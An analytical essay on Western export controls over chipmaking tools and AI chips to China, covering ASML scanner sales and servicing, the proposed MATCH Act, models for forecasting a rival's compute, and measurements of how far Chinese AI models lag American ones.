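Huawei uses up dies and memory with every Ascend chip it makes, but a factory can keep using the same lithography machine for years. If the factory has 30 machines in storage and installs ten a year, it will have installed them all after three years. Its output then stops growing but doesn't fall.

Unlike stockpiled memory chips, chipmaking machines also need continued service from their maker. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML, the Dutch company that ships about 90 per cent of these scanners, often does the work on site in China. A government that can stop those visits keeps some control over a machine for years after the sale.

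### What five toolmakers sold

The most detailed public data on China's purchases come from an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee obtained sales records from ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. These five companies together have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The records cover their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee assumed the figures were accurate and showed each company the findings about it.

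Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25 to 39 per cent. By these figures, sales to the rest of the world fell by about 13 per cent over the same two years. The toolmakers therefore probably had enough capacity to fill large Chinese orders, which allowed buyers who feared controls to stockpile.

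ASML's sales changed the most:

| China's share of ASML's lithography machines, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older deep ultraviolet machines without immersion | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By value, China's share of ASML's sales in 2024 was only 36 per cent, because the Dutch government bars ASML from exporting to China its most expensive machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

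Some of the growth in immersion scanners came from Chinese buyers switching to an older model. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. American rules restricted that model only for certain advanced factories, so other Chinese buyers could still get it.

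Restrictions on named companies also shifted orders to companies that were not yet restricted. Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on American restricted lists fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies on those lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, because sales to companies not yet listed grew by more than the amount lost. The committee did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

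Most American restrictions on listed buyers did not apply to foreign toolmakers. In 2024 the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion.

### The surge of 2023 and the years since

In the third quarter of 2023, when the Dutch licence requirement took effect, China provided 46 per cent of ASML's system sales, and revenue from China was 82 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, according to TechPowerUp. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that China's share then fell to 41 per cent for 2024 and 33 per cent for 2025. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026. The committee's figure of 36 per cent for 2024 is also a share of total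 sales.

China's share of ASML's sales can fall even if Chinese factories buy as many machines as before, because demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales to other countries. WinFuture cites estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If those numbers are right, purchases of the main immersion model barely changed while China's share of ASML's sales fell by eight percentage points.

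### Counting the scanners

The annual estimates come from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which puts total deliveries to China since 2012 at about 343 immersion scanners. WinFuture's summary lists 270 of the NXT:1980i, 22 of the NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. The other 45 or so are presumably older models. CTS estimates that the purchases of 2024 and 2025 cost more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million a machine.

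Fedasiuk and Torres also estimated about 90 machines for 2024, by multiplying the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide that year by the committee's figure of 70 per cent. The agreement lends the figure some support, but both estimates may rest on the same data, and WinFuture notes that the CTS figures cannot be confirmed from ASML's published accounts.

Most of these machines are probably better described as an installed base than a stockpile, since the total covers 14 years of deliveries. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) calls all of them a stockpile. It is unclear how many still work. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, puts the number in operation at 350. If that is right, none of the machines CTS counted have been retired or stored, unless CTS missed some.

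The claim that 270 of the scanners can make 7 nm chips also needs qualifying. An NXT:1980i can print features down to about 38 nm in one exposure. Factories make finer features through multi-patterning, exposing the same layer two, three or four times and aligning each pass with the last to within a few nanometres. The committee says that SMIC's 7 nm production on these machines appears to have much lower efficiency and yield. Ball (2025) told Congress that the same type of machine also makes ordinary 28 nm chips. It is therefore impossible to tell from a purchase alone whether a factory plans to make AI processors.

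In 2023 TechPowerUp wrongly reported that ASML aimed to install 500 to 600 deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners in China by about the end of 2025. ASML blamed a mistranslation, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023). The company was aiming for the capacity to make 600 a year for the whole world.

### Storing machines or building factories

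The committee says that gaps in American controls let China acquire "vast stockpiles" of equipment. But its data measure sales, so we can't tell from them whether the machines are in use or in storage. ASML attributes Chinese demand to expansion. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that investment in chip production was supporting demand and that continued factory construction should support it in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang. ASML has an interest in this explanation, because lawmakers worry less about machines for new factories than about stockpiled ones.

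ASML likely knows which scanners are running, because its engineers service them and, according to @lithos_graphein, the machines generate data that even their owners can't see. The company could probably settle much of the argument by publishing a count of delivered machines that have never started production, which would be the best measure of a stockpile.

Without that count, outsiders can still check whether buyers are acquiring tools in the right proportions. A new factory needs machines for deposition, etching and inspection as well as lithography. China's share of ASML's immersion scanners grew 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2024, while Chinese spending on equipment from the five toolmakers grew 1.7-fold. Unless ASML's worldwide output of scanners fell, scanner deliveries to China grew faster than its equipment purchases overall. This hints that Chinese buyers were stockpiling the machines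 most at risk of being restricted. But late deliveries of old orders could produce the same pattern, and some factories may already have had spare etching machines.

A company with years of scanners in storage can cut its later orders, while one that is expanding has to keep buying. Fedasiuk and Torres say that slow Dutch rulemaking gave Chinese firms "a two-year window to stockpile". If so, purchases should have dropped after the Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:1980i in September 2024. The CTS estimates show almost no drop in 2025. Either the firms were expanding their factories, or they expected stricter controls and kept stockpiling.

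Dutch licences must have let Chinese firms keep buying at least some tools. Ball says that the Netherlands let some Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chips. The Dutch government could refuse a licence, though it rarely did if the CTS figures are right. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, therefore goes too far in calling China's access to older lithography equipment "unchecked".

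The two explanations can also both be true. By the earlier buyer's calculation for a slow-ageing tool, an even chance of a cut-off justifies buying up to 4.6 years ahead. A chipmaker could plan a real factory, order its scanners three years early and install them as each hall is finished. A ban on sales would do little to that chipmaker until it had installed all the scanners it had stored.

A ban on servicing could affect the chipmaker much sooner. If it depends on ASML's engineers to set up new scanners, the scanners still in crates might be the first to lose their value.

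### Who may service the machines today

Americans need a BIS licence to support Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and this includes servicing machines already installed. According to the committee, no allied government has a comparable rule for all tools and services.

ASML may provide basic maintenance but not upgrades that would materially improve a scanner's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. BIS's December 2024 rule also restricted software that could unlock older scanners for multi-patterning. Chinese factories have responded by upgrading scanners on their own.

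One of the seven repair centres ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. But ASML does not need American permission for most of what it sends from the Netherlands, so it may have serviced the same customers anyway.

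### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Democrats and Republicans introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House as H.R. 8170. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by statute, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. A countrywide ban would remove the incentive to order through a company that Washington has not yet listed.

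The servicing provision in the U.S. Senate bill S. 4281 is narrower than the sales ban. It calls for allied governments to require a licence for servicing equipment "at any covered facility" and to deny such licences as a matter of policy. A scanner in a factory that isn't covered could apparently still be serviced. Its owner might then pass spare parts to a covered factory, and the parts would be hard to trace.

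Bills in Congress also set deadlines for American officials. H.R. 8170, as first printed by the U.S. Congress, gave them 60 days to identify the tools that matter most. An amended text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) prepared for a committee meeting on 22 April allowed 90 days and added a review of Chinese factories. A March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) required American regulations within 150 days of enactment.

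If the allies have not acted by the deadline, Washington would use the foreign direct product rule to control their companies' machines. The sponsors' press release, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Goodlander), says this would happen if allies "cannot demonstrate progress", which is a looser test than matching American controls and leaves room for negotiation.

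ASML would find such a rule hard to ignore because a California company, Cymer, makes light sources for its machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says a toolmaker that kept servicing machines in China in breach of the rule could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have assets seized.

The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass by the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might not make it into that bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Congress may not consider the proposal until 2027.

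Even if the bill passed quickly and became law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, giving buyers almost 14 months' warning from the bill's introduction. At the pace CTS estimates for 2025, Chinese factories could receive about 100 more immersion scanners in that time. Each further three-month delay would allow about 22 more. Deliveries could be lower if Dutch officials refuse more licences or ASML runs short of machines.

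### How quickly output would fall without service

A servicing ban would soon affect the immersion scanners already in China. They are due for maintenance every six months, so if the dates are spread evenly, half would be overdue after three months and all after six. But an overdue scanner can keep running, and there are no public data on how long one works without ASML's help.

The result depends heavily on how many scanners fail each year. The table starts with 343 working machines and assumes that nobody adds or repairs any:

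| Share of working scanners lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 250 | 203 |
| 25% | 257 | 145 | 81 |
| 50% | 172 | 43 | 11 |

Production of AI chips could fall more slowly than the number of scanners, because making the chips takes so few scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one scanner could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year. If it makes half that many, and a 7 nm wafer needs 120 exposures, it can process 10,000 wafers a year. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. If a wafer has room for 140 dies and a fifth of them work, Huawei needs about 57,000 wafers, which would occupy six scanners full-time.

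The real number is certainly higher, because factories can't balance their machines perfectly and SMIC also uses its advanced lines for phone chips. But even 30 scanners would be less than a tenth of the fleet. As machines failed, Chinese companies could keep the AI lines running with parts and engineers from factories that make chips for cars and appliances. A servicing ban might then hurt ordinary chip production years before it limited Huawei.

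Multi-patterning depends on lining up one exposure with the next, so a scanner that drifts slightly out of adjustment may ruin 7 nm wafers while still printing good 28 nm ones. The advanced lines could therefore lose yield within months even with every scanner still running, and a count of working machines would not show the loss.

Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Chinese factories can use the warning period to prepare by buying spare parts and training their own technicians. A two-year supply of the parts that wear out fastest could postpone much of the decline by about two years, but it would not help if an unusual part broke or a fault needed ASML's software to diagnose.

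A slow decline could still be serious, since replacements are scarce. China was due to make only about five immersion scanners in 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the mid-2030s as its starting point for when China will produce them on a commercial scale. A ban on servicing would probably reduce yields on advanced chips first, and total chip output over several years. A sudden halt looks unlikely unless ASML can disable the machines remotely or the factories depend on it for something they need every week.

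### Objections from ASML and allied governments

ASML's main argument is that the MATCH Act would backfire. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang. The committee had already rejected this kind of argument. It said China was spending so much on its own toolmakers, including at least $48 billion in the latest round of one state fund, that they might be unable to absorb more.

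That answers the point about money, but @lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban would make Chinese factories more willing to let rival toolmakers take apart their scanners. A factory that does this today risks losing the machine's output and ASML's support. After a ban, it would have much less to lose. Chinese engineers could then study the whole fleet part by part and collect the operating data that ASML now keeps to itself. @lithos_graphein thinks this data is worth more than the machines, and that the West should keep selling some scanners so that Chinese factories stay dependent.

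The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates how much a ban would change. China already owns hundreds of scanners and could spare a few for study, regardless of the terms of the service contract. Manufacturing a part is also much harder than knowing how it works. ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors is the German company Zeiss, and the committee says Chinese toolmakers still lack optics of that quality. The operating data could be a larger gain, though outsiders can't easily judge how much it would reveal.

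Money explains part of the opposition. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The long-term loss could be smaller. The committee quotes Peter Wennink, a former ASML chief executive, as saying that if China were shut out, customers would build the factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". Servicing income is harder to replace, because new factories in other countries wouldn't bring back the work of repairing scanners already in China.

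The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. It considers the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in December, and the trade minister was due in Washington that month to lobby against the bill. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

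Dutch cooperation matters because the engineers who service scanners in Chinese factories work for ASML, a Dutch company under Dutch law. While ASML services the scanners, the Dutch government can threaten to stop the service, or offer to continue it in return for limits on what Chinese factories make. After several years of a ban, the scanners still running will be the ones Chinese technicians have learned to maintain, so an offer to resume service will give the Dutch government much less leverage.

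## Forecasting a rival's capability when controls work with a delay

Stored chips, stored memory and working scanners all add to a country's computing power, but at different times. To forecast how much a rival will have, an analyst can keep an account of what comes in and what goes out:

next year's compute = this year's compute − retirements + imports + domestic output + smuggled chips + change in rented capacity

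An export control usually affects only one or two of these terms. A ban on sales, for example, sets legal imports to zero but doesn't retire any chips.

The analyst has to measure every term by computing performance rather than number of chips, because chips differ so much in power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire calculated that Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Even a correct total can overstate the computing power available to laboratories. CSIS cited an analysis attributing China's shortage of compute in early 2025 mainly to poor deployment, with many small data centres sitting idle.

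Domestic chip output also depends on hidden stocks of equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools because they expected controls, never used some of them, and sold them to SMIC around the start of 2025. One source described the approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". An analyst who tracked only SMIC's own purchases would have underestimated how many AI chips it could soon make.

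### Keeping up with a growing leader

In this illustrative example, a country under export controls starts with 20 per cent of the leader's compute, gets no new chips and retires 10 per cent of its existing ones each year. The leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. In the table, the leader starts with 100 units.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
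| Target's compute | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Target's compute as a share of the leader's | 20% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Target's compute if it stockpiled 50% more | 30 | 27 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Share with the stockpile | 30% | 10.8% | 3.9% | 1.4% |

The rates are rough but have some basis in data. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, though a country's total compute may grow more slowly. In their dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent, which makes China's share one-fifth of America's.

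The target loses little of its own compute. Almost all of the fall in its share comes from the leader's growth, and a stockpile does nothing about that. The extra 50 per cent postpones the decline by

ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 0.9) = 0.40 years,

or just under five months. Doubling the initial stock would gain about eight months. To still have 20 per cent of the leader's compute after two years, the target would need a stockpile almost seven times as large as everything it was already running.

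A modest flow of new chips helps the target more than a modest stockpile. If domestic factories and smugglers together added chips equal to half the target's stock each year, its share would still fall steeply, to 11 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after two, but by the second year it would be better off than with the stockpile.

The control may also speed up the leader. CSIS argues that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip kept out of China went to another buyer, usually in the United States.

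### Reaching a fixed level

Some dangers depend on what an AI model can do, regardless of how good the best model elsewhere is. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous even if another country has a model ten times better. For such dangers, the target's share of the leader's compute is the wrong thing to forecast.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a stock of compute that shrinks by 10 per cent a year can still do 5.4 times as much each year as the year before (0.9 × 6).

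Suppose a dangerous capability takes ten times the leader's initial compute with today's algorithms, and both countries get every algorithmic improvement at the same time. The table shows how long each country needs to reach that capability.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Leader | Target | Target with 50% stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 10 months | 28 months | 25 months |
| Threefold | 14 months | 47 months | 42 months |
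| None | 30 months | Never | Never |

With sixfold gains, the target reaches the dangerous level after 28 months without buying any chips, even though it then has less than 2 per cent of the leader's compute. The control has only delayed the danger, although it has been a great success by the relative measure.

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the target's wait far more than the stockpile does. Assuming threefold gains, the Epoch AI estimate that CSIS used in March 2025, rather than sixfold gains lengthens the wait by a year and a half, while the stockpile shortens it by three to five months. If the leader's laboratories kept their improvements secret and the target got them a year late, a target without a stockpile would need 41 months even with sixfold gains.

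The calculation probably overstates what old chips can do. Some algorithmic improvements may work only at a scale that the target can't reach, and a laboratory with customers to serve can't devote its whole stock to training. Some dangers may also not have a fixed capability threshold. An attacker whose model can break into today's computer networks may fail against defenders who have used a better model to repair them, in which case relative capability matters again.

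### The DeepSeek dispute

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators concluded that American export controls had failed. Written out, their argument is:

1. The controls were supposed to keep Chinese laboratories well behind American ones.
2. Two years after the controls began, DeepSeek built a model close to the best American ones.
3. If the controls had been working, it could not have done so.
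4. So the controls don't work.

Two months earlier, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had made a similar case in *Whack-a-Chip* about Tencent's language model Hunyuan-Large. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20 chips, which American rules then allowed. Gupta and colleagues credited software techniques, such as splitting a model across many chips and using less precise arithmetic, and concluded that further limits on chips would not be enough to hold back Chinese AI.

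DeepSeek's model was good, though not quite as good as the excitement suggested. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen (who also wrote the CSIS report) compared the company's January 2025 models to the best American ones of summer 2024, a gap of about half a year.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "two years after the controls began". DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model released just before R1, on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. A laboratory with 10,000 H800s could do that in under 12 days, so a fairly small stock of chips from old purchases was enough, even allowing for the many earlier experiments. V3's quality in December 2024 is therefore evidence about the rules in force when DeepSeek bought its chips. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the "lagging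 impact" of the flawed October 2022 rule.

Defending the later rules this way means conceding that the first one failed. The defense also assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about which chips it used. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to export to China, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. If R1 was trained on them, it is evidence that enforcement was failing too.

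A good Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls are useless, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. The best available evidence is indirect. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. His complaint is fairly credible because a Chinese executive has little to gain from telling Washington that its policy hurts. In early 2025, DeepSeek had to temporarily stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it had run out of computing capacity.

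The software argument is weaker than it looks, because American laboratories can use the same techniques on far more chips. Gupta and colleagues also seem to have underestimated Tencent's handicap. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but according to Pilz and colleagues, its raw computing power is only one-seventh of the H100's. Even with the H20's fast memory, Tencent probably had to use many more chips or wait much longer than a laboratory with H100s.

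### Putting a date on the effect

CSIS also argued that the "most significant impacts of the export controls are likely in the future". This may well be true, but CSIS gave no date, so no evidence can count against it. Supporters of the controls can say that the old chips have not yet run out if Chinese models stay close to American ones, and that the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind. Critics of the controls also make undated forecasts. Gupta and colleagues wrote that Chinese chips could match American ones "in due course", which is just as hard to refute.

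The stock-and-flow account can be used to estimate when a rival will reach a given capability. Suppose that a country's AI capability depends on its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its efficiency sixfold, the product grows 15-fold a year. A target country with the same algorithms and a fifth of the compute is then about seven months behind. If its supply of new compute stopped entirely, the lag would grow to about 12 months after one year and 16 months after two.

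The forecast would be wrong if a complete cut-off lasted two years and the lag was still seven months. That would mean either that the rates are wrong or that compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

The forecast also explains why the dispute has gone on so long. Even a perfect control adds only four or five months to the lag in a year, and real controls leak, so they would add less. Measurements of the lag differ from one another by more than this, so the effect would be hard to detect.

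### How far behind are Chinese models?

| Source | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months behind on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models against closed ones, early 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
| DeepSeek | Its own tests of V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months behind |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
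| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Epoch AI's four-month figure is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese gap, but it is based on a different comparison from Epoch AI's seven-month average. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British figures.

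The most useful comparison is between the two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they concern the same model in the same month. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so that DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers. It then used a method from school examinations. Each AI model gets an ability score θ and each question a difficulty score δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

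p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The method puts models on one scale even when some questions are much harder than others. On that scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it appeared to match models only two months old.

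The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and V4 Pro scored 90. When both models are this close to full marks, their scores can't be far apart, even if one is much more capable. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44.

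This is a good reason to distrust gaps given as percentages. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already described the gap as almost completely closed. Both claims could be consistent with a lag of several months.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July 2026, received two opposite verdicts within a week. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models at building the visible parts of websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that K3 trailed the best American models in two cyber tests. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of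 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

CAISI is part of a government that wants its controls to look effective, and outsiders can't check its private tests. Its method is still the most careful of these, and the gap for difficult work is probably closer to eight months than two. None of the measurements suggests the gap grew between 2023 and mid-2026, and the British ones suggest it shrank.

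### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The controls' largest effects are still to come (CSIS, March 2025) | Any evidence would fit | Can't be scored |
| An American lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic, even with very strict controls (CSIS, March 2025) | Most estimates are between 4 and 8 months | Right so far, but easy to get right |
| China will have millions of Huawei's Ascend chips within a year or two (CSIS, March 2025) | About 1.4 million shipped from January 2025 to June 2026, after 507,000 in 2024 | Probably right, if it means a running total |
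| Huawei will make 400,000 Ascends in 2025 (McGuire's middle case, December 2025) | 812,000 shipped | Much too low |
| Huawei will make no more than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 (McGuire's high case) | Roughly 3%, on Epoch AI's production estimate | Probably right |
| Huawei will make no more than 2% in 2027 (McGuire's high case) | None yet | Open |

McGuire said 800,000 chips in 2025 was double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire's middle case was well below what Huawei shipped, even after allowing for some of those chips being 910Bs rather than the larger 910Cs he assumed.

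McGuire's main conclusion still holds because he also considered a case in which Huawei makes twice as many chips. In that case, Huawei makes two million Ascends in 2026 and still produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million, which implies roughly 3 per cent if Nvidia makes as many chips as McGuire assumed. His range was wide enough to allow for surprises like the change of chip design that made Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 inaccurate.

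Forecasts of compute have been reasonably accurate, but the gap between Chinese and American models has hardly changed. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that Huawei would produce a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but been badly wrong to infer that Chinese models would fall years behind. That inference fails partly because Huawei's chips were only one source of Chinese compute.

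### Other explanations for the gap

American policy changed during the forecast period. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of H200 chips to China. McGuire calculated that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power in one year than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing held back most imports. Forecasters who assume strict controls now have to specify which controls they mean.

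Beijing's reluctance also counts against McGuire's judgment that its earlier refusal of H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing still held back. It may have been holding out for even better chips, but it now seems at least as likely that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

Rented computing is harder to allow for, because a comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's counts it as American capacity. The amount seems to have been large. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

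Smuggled Nvidia chips distort the comparison in the same way. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were, which CSIS considers strong evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation lets a follower gain capability without the compute needed to discover it. It also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's, because better leading models produce better outputs to train on. The lag can then stay at several months while the compute gap grows, as it seems to have done since 2023.

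In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capability from the part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. Only the homegrown part depends on China's own compute, talent and data. The division is sensible but hard to measure, since a single model usually draws on both.

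In November 2026 two of these sources were restricted at almost the same time, when BIS brought remote computing under its controls and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to new Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to both changes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. If nine months is the total gap, it is barely more than CAISI measured in the spring.

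Moonshot's estimate is the better forecast to watch because it includes a condition and a number. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would be due around January 2027 at the old pace, and in July or later at the slower pace. A January release would not refute the estimate, because some data centres have until February to get a licence, and Moonshot could finish a model on computing power it rented earlier.

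If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether lost computing or lost distillation was responsible. Comparing laboratories might help, because a shortage of rented chips should mainly hurt companies that own few chips, while the loss of distillation should hurt every laboratory that relied on it, including those with plenty of hardware.

### Secrecy

All of these calculations start from an estimate of how much compute the target already has, and controls give the target reasons to hide it. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led the US government to put their makers and operators on the Entity List. Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China began to publish less about its supercomputers. In 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

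Controls on AI chips added a legal reason for Chinese companies not to disclose which chips they use. As CSIS points out, if DeepSeek had trained a model on H100s and said so, it would have been admitting to activity illegal under American law. Chinese companies also have reason to keep quiet about chips they bought legally, since publicity about a good model trained on a permitted chip may encourage Washington to ban that chip.

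Pilz and colleagues tested whether secrecy had damaged their data and found limited harm. The number of Chinese systems they could add fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. Their data consistently covered between 10 and 20 per cent of a market research firm's estimate of all Chinese AI compute, about the same as their coverage for the United States.

The dataset includes 20 to 37 per cent of all the H100s that Nvidia had made, but only about 2 per cent of the A800s, H800s and H20s that it designed for China. Chinese companies bought those three models between one control and the next, so public data are poorest for the stocks that matter most in forecasting a rival's capability.

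When an analyst scales the data up to a national total, a range of 10 to 20 per cent makes the highest estimate twice the lowest. In the example with no new supply, a twofold error in the target's starting stock shifts the date at which the target falls to any given share of the leader's compute by about eight months. This is longer than the delay from the 50 per cent stockpile, so an observer could miss the stockpile or infer one that doesn't exist.

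Published research can fill some of the gaps. Gupta and colleagues used the code Tencent released with its models to work out what kind of chip the company had used. The code called a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, used a number format that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and for Hunyuan-Large switched on a feature that Nvidia limits to data-centre products. These clues left only a few possible chips, but did not distinguish a legal H20 from a banned H100. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's design choices make sense only for chips with slow connections, which supports the company's claim to have used H800s.

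The method works only while laboratories keep publishing. Gupta and colleagues describe a Tencent project for generating video games whose website disappeared after its release in September 2024. Two months later, the same team published what seems to be the same project under a new name, in a paper that listed eight H100s and no longer mentioned Tencent.

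## How the delay changes what each side in a race does

Stockpiles are often secret, but both governments usually know that one exists and that it won't last, so they can act before the shortage begins.

### The window

The window is the period when the target still has its stock but expects to weaken, while the controller expects its lead to grow. For Country B, it opens with the newspaper story of 1 January 2030 and closes 21 months later, when the leading laboratory releases its disappointing model. Throughout that period, B's leaders have reason to think they could get a better deal this year than next. A's leaders can make the same calculation and may decide to wait.

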